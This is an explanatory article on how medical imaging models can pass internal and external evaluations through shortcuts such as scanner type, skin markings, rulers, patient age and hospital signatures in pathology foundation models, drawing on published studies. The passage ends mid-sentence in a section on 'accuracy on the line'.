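# Hidden assumptions in medical imaging models that pass evaluation by accident

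## What a test of a medical imaging model takes for granted

A medical imaging model is a program that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and estimates how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Developers test these models before hospitals use them, and the test score is usually the main evidence that a model works. That evidence holds for future patients only if their scans resemble the test scans in every respect that affects the model's output, and nobody can list all of those respects. For example, if the hospital that supplied the test scans sends its sickest patients to one machine, a model that detects only which machine took the scan can score well until the hospital changes its routine.

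### Training and testing

To build such a model, developers collect thousands of scans and label each one, typically "disease" or "no disease", based on a radiologist's reading or a later test such as a biopsy. The model is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are arbitrary at the start, so the model's scores are too. A training algorithm compares each score with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

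The procedure does not specify what the disease looks like or where it appears on the image. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes the problem formally. Developers want a function f that turns any scan x into the right label y. They cannot write f down, so they settle for an approximation f\* that fits the training scans. Infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of scans perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm returns.

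They therefore keep some labelled scans out of training and test the model on those. The table shows invented results for 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia.

| | Model reports pneumonia | Model reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| No pneumonia | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, here 85/100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves alone, here 810/900, or 90%. (More than half of the 175 alarms are still false, because patients without pneumonia are so much more numerous.)

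Both figures depend on the operating point, the threshold score above which the model reports disease. Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice should rest on medical consequences, not on a statistical optimum. Its example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each necessary one.

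The most common summary figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0; the ovarian model reached 0.91 on 894 women. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, it can be high even when the model's probabilities lead to very bad decisions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery. An operating point that suits one hospital may also work poorly at another. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a chest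 X-ray model whose specificity at one fixed operating point ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

The source of the test scans matters as much as the measures developers compute from them. An internal test uses held-out scans from the same source as the training scans. An external test uses scans from a source not used in training, usually another hospital. Papers often call either one "validation", a term that *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani and Klontzas, 2024) discourages as ambiguous. External tests were once rare. Kelly and colleagues cite a review of 516 imaging studies in which 6% had one.

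External tests are used to check how a model handles distribution shift, which is any difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is later used on. The patients may be older, the scanners newer, or the disease less common. An internal test cannot reveal the effects of such differences, because randomly splitting one hospital's scans excludes them by design. An external test includes only the differences between the first hospital and the second, which may not be the ones that matter.

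### Confounders, shortcuts and hidden assumptions

A model that does not detect pneumonia could still produce the results in the invented table. Suppose hospital staff use a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to walk, including 85 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and 90 of the 900 without. A model that reports pneumonia whenever the image comes from the portable machine, regardless of how the lungs look, would give exactly the counts above, with a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.875.

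Severity of illness is a confounder here, a factor linked both to the look of the image (through the choice of machine) and to the diagnosis. The visual trace of the portable machine is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data without being a sign of the disease. The score depends on a hidden assumption, a condition on how the data arise that must hold for the score to carry over to use, but that nobody has stated or checked. Here, the assumption is that staff will keep choosing the machine as they did when the hospital collected the scans. If they start to use it for half of all patients, ill or not, sensitivity and specificity both drop to 50% and the AUROC to 0.5. Kelly and colleagues describe a real pneumonia model that had learned this association.

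Researchers use terms in this area loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as names for one phenomenon. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends keeping "confounder" for the common cause behind a correlation and "shortcut" for a model's reliance on it. The survey also separates correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, as when a disease becomes more common with age. Others come from how a dataset was assembled, for instance by recruiting young volunteers as the healthy group. There is no particular reason to expect the second kind to reappear in a clinic.

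Networks learn shortcuts because training rewards any cue that lowers the error, and the irrelevant cue is often simpler or less noisy than the relevant one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned position. A rule based on shape would have passed the same internal test, and so would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the old layout could not have shown whether the network was using position or shape.

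The classic case of a right answer for the wrong reason is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements. It got 89% of answers right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not.

### Passing by accident

Tests of medical models usually have a pass mark, such as an AUROC of 0.85. A model passes by accident when it reaches that mark only because the test data share a property that the intended use does not guarantee. The same model would score below the mark on data that lacked the property but were otherwise the same. The portable-machine rule fits this definition, since it scored 0.875 before the change of routine and 0.5 after it.

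A model that uses a shortcut has not passed by accident if it would also have passed without it. A model that did pass by accident may work well for years, as long as the hidden assumption happens to hold. Whether a model passed by accident also depends on its intended use. If a hospital commits in writing to one imaging protocol and checks that staff follow it, the model's dependence on that protocol becomes a stated condition of use.

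Three better-known faults can also make a model look better than it is. One is overfitting, in which the model learns peculiarities of the training scans that do not recur, such as a speck of dust on the film of a patient who had a tumour. An ordinary internal test exposes this, because the held-out films lack the speck. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say that overfitted rules fail on new data from the same source, whereas shortcuts work on that data but fail on data from elsewhere.

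Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches training. If two of a patient's three X-rays are in the training set and the third is in the test set, a network can recognize the patient's ribs and return the label it learned from the other two. The test score then overstates how well the network would do even on new patients at the same hospital in the same week. Developers can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's scans on one side of the split, but that would not fix the problem with the portable machine.

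Wrong labels make a test score unreliable. Software that extracts labels from radiologists' reports may read "pneumonia has resolved" as pneumonia, and a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct. A model can also pass by accident when every label is correct and patients are properly divided between the training and test sets. Its score then accurately measures its performance on the test scans, but it is a mistake to expect the same score elsewhere.

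### What makes a correlation "spurious"

Writers on machine learning usually call the correlation behind a shortcut "spurious", and they mean different things by it. In statistics the word has a settled sense: the two quantities move together by chance or through some third factor, and changing one would not change the other. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on this causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation does not generalise beyond the training data. Another 104 papers called it irrelevant to the task, 80 appealed to the harm it does, and 53 objected that a human would not use it. (Many papers gave more than one ground.)

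Both criteria have problems. Requiring a correlation to generalise means specifying which patients it must generalise to, and Bell and Wang found that papers rarely do this. They need to, because no correlation survives every conceivable change in the data. The causal criterion is clear in principle, but researchers can't intervene to test it when a model is trained on a fixed archive of scans. It also rules out some useful cues. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both follow the phase of the moon, so either predicts the other quite well although neither causes it.

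Human practice is an odd standard for systems that are meant to exceed it. Kelly and colleagues give the example of networks that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, using a signal that clinicians cannot perceive. Harm depends on whose errors count and how much. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, combines two of the criteria, calling a correlation a shortcut only if it is both non-causal and unstable under distribution shift.

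A model can score higher on a test and become less fair when it relies on a patient's age. Chest X-rays reveal age fairly well, and age is linked to many diseases. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained models to find pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and then altered the training data. They dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the average age gap between the two groups from about 3 years to 11. The mean AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, since age now carried more information about the label, but fairness got much worse. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, error rates varied by an average of 47% per decade of patient age for those trained on the altered data, compared with 1.6% for those trained on data in which the two groups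 had similar ages.

Whether the correlation between age and disease is spurious depends on the criterion. On the causal criterion it often isn't, since ageing itself raises the risk of many conditions. A human expert would also use it, as doctors routinely consider a patient's age. The test of harm suggests that it is spurious, because Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, found that ordinarily trained chest X-ray models missed more disease in younger patients and raised more false alarms in older ones. Whether the correlation generalises depends on the next hospital, because age helps the model only if disease follows age there as it did in training, and otherwise misleads it.

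Removing age from the model may also remove diagnostic information. Kurian and colleagues instead penalised only the dominant linear trend between age and the model's errors. For detecting an enlarged heart, this reduced the disparity per decade of age from about 32% to 21% and lowered the AUROC by about a third of a percentage point. A standard method that tries to remove age entirely did nearly as well when training and test patients had similar ages, but it was no better than ordinary training when their ages differed most.

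Researchers who study age in medical images use the word "shortcut" differently. Brown and colleagues reserve it for an effect of age that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, asks why age improves performance in some cases. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, and ageing both alter the optic disc, so removing age information from a model might also remove real signs of glaucoma. On one set of retinal photographs, whose healthy subjects were younger than its patients, removing age and sex lowered AUROC by up to 0.09. When Sharma compared diseased and healthy eyes from people of similar age, the drop was no longer detectable. Sharma concluded that the models had been using age as a stand-in for the diagnosis, and calls this a shortcut. With only 79 matched pairs, the comparison could have missed a small biological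 overlap. A gain of 0.09 is considerable by most standards, so Brown and colleagues' definition might not count this use of age as a shortcut.

However that dispute is settled, the hidden assumption is that disease becomes more common with age about as steeply among the patients the hospital will scan as it did among the patients in the test. A hospital can check this against its own records.

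## Properties of the data that models have relied on

Age is a characteristic of the patient, but many other cues that models have relied on come from the hospital, such as the machine that took the image, the routine for assigning patients to machines, or something a doctor did to the patient beforehand.

### Machines and hospital routine

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues measured how well models can predict details of a hospital's routine from an X-ray. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients and trained models on 17,587 of the images. About 3% of the X-rays collected showed a fracture. One model predicted fracture, and others predicted 19 facts about the patient or the visit: five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 details of hospital routine,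 such as the scanner, the radiation dose, the technician and the urgency of the order.

The models predicted all 19 facts from the image better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, but only 0.78 for the fracture itself. Fifteen of the 19 facts were also associated with fracture across the whole dataset, so a model could use them as shortcuts. A model that used only the hospital details and no image predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

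To find out whether the image model used these cues, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set but not the model. They kept the 207 X-rays with a fracture and selected about as many without one, matching the two groups on more and more factors, such as how often patients had fallen and which scanners were used. Once the groups were matched on a factor, it no longer helped to tell them apart.

| How the researchers chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUROC |
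|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital routine | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was guessing or very nearly so. Almost all of its earlier success came from the matched variables. (Part of the drop may have another cause, since patients who closely resemble fracture patients may also have hips that are harder to judge.)

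A hip fracture model does not have to rely on cues other than the fracture. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on a stronger model built by another group, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. Their own model used X-rays shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, which may hide fine cracks, and a model gains more from other cues when the disease is harder to detect.

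A model whose score partly reflects a patient's history can mislead a radiologist who already knows that history. The radiologist may raise the estimated risk because the patient has had a fall, then raise it again because the model predicts a fracture, unaware that the fall contributed to the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the model's score and the patient's traits as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

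The hidden assumption is that the hospital will keep choosing scanners and setting priorities for patients with suspected fractures as it did when it took these X-rays.

A network can learn to tell scanners apart by their images even when the scanners are of the same type. In photoacoustic imaging, a scanner sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) reports that four scanners sold under one model name each left their own marks on the images. One had 4 broken sensors out of 256, and in another every eighth sensor recorded its signal slightly early. Even after the researchers corrected the images for the known faults, a network could tell two of the scanners apart with 100% accuracy. It still reached an AUROC of 0.98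 from a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image.

Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, from images of the calf. Each training set contained 96 people, 48 with the disease and 48 without, and each of the two scanners had imaged 48 of them. Only the pairing of scanner and disease changed. At a correlation of 0, each scanner had imaged 24 patients and 24 healthy people. At 0.5, one scanner had imaged 36 patients and 12 healthy people, and the other had imaged 12 patients and 36 healthy people. At 1, one scanner had imaged all the patients. (The measure is the phi coefficient. With groups of equal size, it is the share of people who fit the pattern minus the share who do not, so 72/96 − 24/96 = 0.5.)

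The table gives the AUROC for each strength of correlation. Cells with two values show one for each pairing, with the patients mostly on one scanner or mostly on the other.

| Correlation in training | Test set with the same correlation | Test set with none | Test set with the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.64 |
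| 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.25 / 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

An internal test has the same correlation as the training data, so the model's score on it rises from 0.77 to 1.00 as the shortcut gets stronger. At the same time, the model gets worse at detecting the disease, so a developer who had only the internal test would choose the worst model in the table.

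Models trained with a correlation of 0.25 between scanner and disease lost only 0.03 or 0.04 on an uncorrelated test set, well within the margin of error for so few people. But the same models scored 0.87 when scanner and disease were perfectly correlated in the same direction as in training, and below 0.60 when the correlation was reversed. Bender and colleagues think even a weak correlation had an effect because the scanner was so much easier to recognise than the disease. Errors also affected patients unequally, and in one model trained at a correlation of 0.5, specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the two scanners.

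The two scanners were different versions of the same product, and only one had the European CE mark, so two scanners of the same version might be harder to tell apart. But a single scanner can change over time as its sensors wear out or its software is updated. If a study enrols patients first and healthy volunteers later, a model could use those changes as a shortcut to tell the two groups apart.

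The hidden assumption is that sick and healthy people will be divided between the scanners in the same proportions as in the study.

### Traces of care

Medical images sometimes show signs of what a doctor suspected or has already treated. A dermatologist may draw on the skin around a worrying mole before a surgeon removes it, or place a ruler beside it. A chest X-ray may show a chest drain, a tube that treats a collapsed lung.

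*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a melanoma detector already approved for sale in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with a violet surgical marking. They also cropped the photographs to remove the ink.

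| Photographs | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 | Specificity | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 | 84.1% | 95.7% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 58 | 45.8% | 100% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 3 | 97.2% | 100% | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The AUROC hardly changed, because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas.

Because the same moles appear with and without ink, this comparison is much stronger evidence than one between different patients. It shows that the ink changed the model's output. The proposed reason for the change, that markings were more common around melanomas in the training photographs, remains a conjecture. The cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. Something else near the edges of the photographs may also have caused false alarms.

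Kelly and colleagues mention an earlier skin model that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with cancers in its data. In 2021, Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to photographs of 107 moles and 23 melanomas and ran them through a commercial detector. Without a scale bar, the detector's specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, so in the worst case the detector flagged every harmless mole. Sensitivity did not change significantly. Two of the bars also reduced the AUROC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is barely better than chance at ranking melanomas above moles.

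The other two bars did not significantly reduce specificity. A clinic could therefore use the detector safely for years, then start getting more false positives after buying a camera attachment from another manufacturer.

The hidden assumption is that ink and rulers will appear beside harmless moles as rarely as they did in the training photographs.

### Patient attributes, and the difference between readable and used

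Models can also infer facts about patients that nobody intended them to learn, and race is the best-known example. Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. According to *ShortKit-ML*, findings like this have made demographic shortcuts a central concern in medical imaging.

*ShortKit-ML* used 13 detection methods to look for sex, age and race in seven pretrained networks' internal representations of chest X-rays. Three of the methods reported detections even on artificial data that contained nothing to find. Of the other ten, three to five flagged sex, depending on the network, and three or four flagged age and race. In every network, the same methods flagged age and race, although the two attributes divide patients very differently. The methods' yes-or-no results are probably too coarse to measure how strongly a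 network represents each attribute.

Showing that race, sex or age can be predicted from a medical image does not prove that a diagnostic model uses these attributes. Researchers show this by training a network, or a small classifier attached to one, to predict the attribute, so it is rewarded for finding any trace of it. A diagnostic model is rewarded only for predicting the disease, so the trace is useful to it only if the attribute helps predict the disease in the training data beyond what other signs already provide.

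Suppose, as a simplified example, that a network reduces each chest X-ray to two numbers, z₁ for the cloudiness of the lungs and z₂ for the scanner. A diagnostic score of 3z₁ ignores the scanner, while a score of 3z₁ + 2z₂ depends on it. In both cases z₂ identifies the scanner, so testing whether the scanner can be identified from these numbers does not show whether the score depends on it.

In the photoacoustic experiment, when scanner and disease were uncorrelated in training, the early layers of the disease models still contained considerable information about the scanner. Yet the models' AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 however the researchers paired scanner and disease in the test set, and sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly between scanners. Bender and colleagues distinguish the scanner's "detectability" from its "utility" for predicting the disease, and in their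 data a detectable scanner did harm only when it was also useful for that prediction.

In the hip study, the perfect score was for recognising the scanner from the X-ray. Even all the hospital details together predicted fracture with an AUROC of only 0.89. *ShortKit-ML* mistakenly cites the study as a case in which the scanner's identity predicted fracture "with perfect accuracy".

Researchers can show that a model uses an attribute by changing the attribute while the disease stays the same, as in the experiments with ink and rulers. Where they can't change it, they can remove its correlation with the disease in the test set, as Badgeley and colleagues did. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) applied the second method to sex, using photoacoustic images of the calf from 147 people. Networks could predict a person's sex from the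 images with an AUROC of 0.75, far less reliably than they could recognise a scanner. Even so, models trained on data in which artery disease was more common in one sex lost up to 0.21 in AUROC on test sets in which the disease was equally common in both. The difference between men and women in the rate of missed disease grew as the training data became more unequal.

The hidden assumption is that artery disease will be divided between men and women in the clinic as it was in the training data. Evidence that race can be read from medical images does not by itself show that a diagnostic model uses race. If a model does, its score relies on the disease differing in frequency between racial groups as it did in the training data.

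### Hospital signatures in pretrained models

Readable information is a greater concern when other developers build on a model, because their data may contain a correlation that makes the information useful. Building on an existing model is now common in medical imaging. A foundation model is a large network trained on a very large and varied collection of images, often without diagnostic labels. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A hospital can train a small classifier on the embeddings of its own labelled images, which takes far fewer labels than training a network from scratch.

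Pathology images are microscope scans of thin slices of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan the slices differently, so their images can look different. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows images of the same kinds of tissue from different hospitals, and one hospital's are markedly more purple than another's.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested how much of this difference remains in the embeddings of ten public foundation models. They took 2,000 small image patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the type of cancer with only 69% to 83%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since some patches may not contain enough tissue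 to reveal the type of cancer. It still leaves no doubt that the embeddings carry the hospital of origin.

The researchers also measured which of the two properties has more influence on what the model treats as similar. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the closest embeddings and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same type of cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre),

adding up each count over all patches. A value above 1 means that neighbours share a type of cancer more often than a hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, passed that mark, with 1.2. Another, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the older version it was meant to improve on.

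More recent models still encode which hospital an image came from. In June 2026 the Berlin research institute BIFOLD announced the publication of PathoROB, a benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. Across 20 foundation models, a classifier could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy, and every model showed some weakness. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as did those trained on images together with text reports. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen also worked on PathoROB, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

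Accuracy at identifying an image's source varies more in radiology. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on chest X-ray embeddings identified the scanner manufacturer from among 15 with 85.7% accuracy, and the institution from among 37 with 46.6%. Guessing among 37 institutions of equal size would give about 3%. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), a network trained specifically to identify an X-ray's source dataset reached 98.96% accuracy on images in which the researchers had blacked out everything except the heart and lungs. Datasets also differ in their patients, so the network may have relied partly on real differences in anatomy or disease.

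Direct evidence shows that hospital signatures affect predictions in pathology. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, which let them trace every error to the neighbours that caused it. If the hospital had no influence, about one in five of the neighbours with the wrong label would come from the same hospital as the patch. The share was higher for every model, and for the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2 it was over 95%. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

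Doctors diagnose from whole slides rather than single patches, however, and combining thousands of patches could in principle dilute the signature. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this with six foundation models and four diagnostic tasks in skin, breast and lung cancer. As in the photoacoustic experiment, they varied the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in training from 0 to 1 and kept the number of slides fixed. The test slides never had the correlation. In most combinations of model and task, accuracy fell substantially as the training correlation increased, so the signature still affected whole-slide diagnosis.

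Some models were much less affected by the hospital shortcut than others. CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on images and text together, performed well on one breast cancer task even at strong correlations. Carretero and colleagues averaged each model's balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) over all strengths of correlation; guessing would give 50%. KEEP scored 86% to 89% on the breast cancer task, depending on how the researchers combined the patches, but only 55% to 58% on a task of finding cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. A low average could reflect either reliance on the hospital or poor performance on the task to begin with.

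The hidden assumption is that each hospital will keep supplying the same mix of diagnoses as it did in the training slides.

Removing the signature would make that assumption unnecessary, but attempts have had mixed results. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a standard correction that estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the numbers in the embedding and reverses the effect. It lowered the average score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, task and method, and raised it in 14. BIFOLD, however, reports that corrections applied after training can substantially reduce, but not eliminate, errors caused by differences between hospitals.

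Further training of the foundation model looks more promising. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that such training raised every model's score on PathoROB's main index by between 0.048 and 0.366, to around 0.9 in many cases, with little loss in ability to tell tissue types apart. The index is calculated differently from the ratio R, so their values can't be compared. A higher index means that tissue type has more influence on the embedding relative to the hospital, but a classifier trained on correlated slides may still use what remains of the hospital signature.

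De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove a hospital's signature from a finished model without bias. Hospitals treat different patients, so the numbers that identify a hospital probably also carry some information about disease, and deleting the signature may delete some of that information too.

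## How a model passes a test at another hospital for the wrong reason

Testing a model at another hospital is the usual safeguard against shortcuts. The argument is that shortcuts come from one hospital's machines, habits and mix of patients, so scans from elsewhere won't contain them, and a model that still scores well must be detecting the disease.

Some shortcuts work at many hospitals because hospitals often do the same thing for the same reason. Almost everywhere, staff bring a portable X-ray machine to patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn that a network could learn to use either as a cue. Models that exploit common medical practice, they write, "may even generalize well but ultimately have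 limited clinical utility".

The second premise fails when a cue is local but the test hospital happens to share it. Two hospitals in the same chain may buy the same scanners and follow the same rules for assigning patients to them. A cue may also be weaker at the test hospital but still strong enough to produce a good score.

### A rule that carries over

Suppose a model detects only whether an X-ray came from a portable machine, and reports pneumonia if it did. At the hospital that supplied the training scans, staff use the portable machine for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If we pair each sick patient with each healthy one, only the sick patient had a portable scan in 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), and both patients get the same score in another 18%. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

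The table follows the same model to two other places.

| Where the model runs | Portable scans among patients with pneumonia | Portable scans among patients without | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| External hospital | 85% | 15% | 0.85 |
| Ward where staff image everyone in bed | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

If the pass mark is 0.85, the model passes its external test. The drop of 0.05 looks like the usual effect of new scanners and new patients. A competing model that detected real signs of pneumonia, with an AUROC of 0.80 at both hospitals, would have scored lower at both. The portable-machine model would also pass at ten more external hospitals with similar routines.

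On the ward, the model flags every patient, which doctors would soon notice. The flaw would be harder to notice in a model that used both the type of machine and some real signs of pneumonia, because its scores would still vary from patient to patient and would often be right, though less often than in either test.

### When the external test worked

External tests do catch some shortcuts. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

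The model's shortcut was to recognise which hospital an image came from. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the same internal test. Another neural network identified which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. It used the metal markers that technicians place in a corner of the image to show left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from most regions of an image without them. All the Indiana patients came from one hospital network, so recognising the source could not help to rank them.

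The model scored 0.931 on pooled X-rays from its two home hospitals, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Pooling the two hospitals had inflated the internal score, so the fall to 0.815 at Indiana does not mean that the model was worse at reading Indiana's X-rays.

To confirm the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

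| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, internal test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals were more unequal, the model did better on data from those hospitals and worse on data from Indiana. This is the pattern we would expect if the argument for external tests is right, and it appeared because the shortcut was useless on Indiana's data.

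The result can also depend on which hospital supplies the test images. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, a clear drop. In Indiana it scored 0.756, which did not differ significantly from its internal score. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.674 to 0.838. A developer with access to Indiana's images but not NIH's could have reported in good faith that the model generalized to a new hospital.

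A hospital that trains a model only for its own use can have the same problem. Emergency staff at Mount Sinai used portable machines from a different manufacturer than ward staff did, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A network told the two groups of images apart without error. Pneumonia was more common among ward patients than emergency patients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the difference between the images as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

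### What survives a failed test

The COVID-19 pandemic led to a rush of models for detecting the disease on chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined several of them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). According to the Allen School, their department at the University of Washington, images of the new disease were scarce, so developers took all their positive cases from one collection and all their negative cases from another. A network could then get every answer right by recognising the collection. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", and it corresponds to a correlation of 1 in the photoacoustic experiment.

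The researchers rebuilt a dataset of this kind, trained several networks on it and tested them on held-out images and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. Performance stayed high on the held-out images but fell by half on the second dataset. They then trained networks on the second dataset, which they had expected to have less confounding because its images came from a single region. The performance of these networks fell about as much when they were tested elsewhere. Maps of the image regions that most affected the output highlighted left-right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them.

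This external test exposed the problem too, but the drop measures only what failed to carry over. The half that survived may not reflect the disease. DeGrave gives the example of a model that predicts COVID-19 is more likely when a patient appears elderly, because the disease is more common in older patients. He calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", though a doctor would not expect it. If patients with COVID-19 are older in both datasets, using age raises the model's score in both.

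The same could be true of sex, or of projection, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. Staff usually image patients from the front if they are in bed and from behind if they can stand, so in almost any hospital projection is a rough guide to how ill someone is. A model that had learned only that COVID-19 patients were older, more often male and more often in bed could score above chance at a new hospital if those differences held there.

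DeGrave thinks that doctors rarely or never used these models in patient care, since they mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. But at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

### Accuracy on the line

Machine learning research outside medicine seemed to give a reason to worry less about shortcuts. Researchers train many models for the same task, measure each one's accuracy on an internal and an external test, and plot one against the other. Very often the points lie close to a rising line, so models that do better on the internal test also do better on the external one. This pattern is called accuracy on the line, after the 2021 paper *Accuracy on the Line*, which reported it for everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, among other tasks.

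Formally, the pattern holds if there is a positive number a and a small number ε such that every model satisfies

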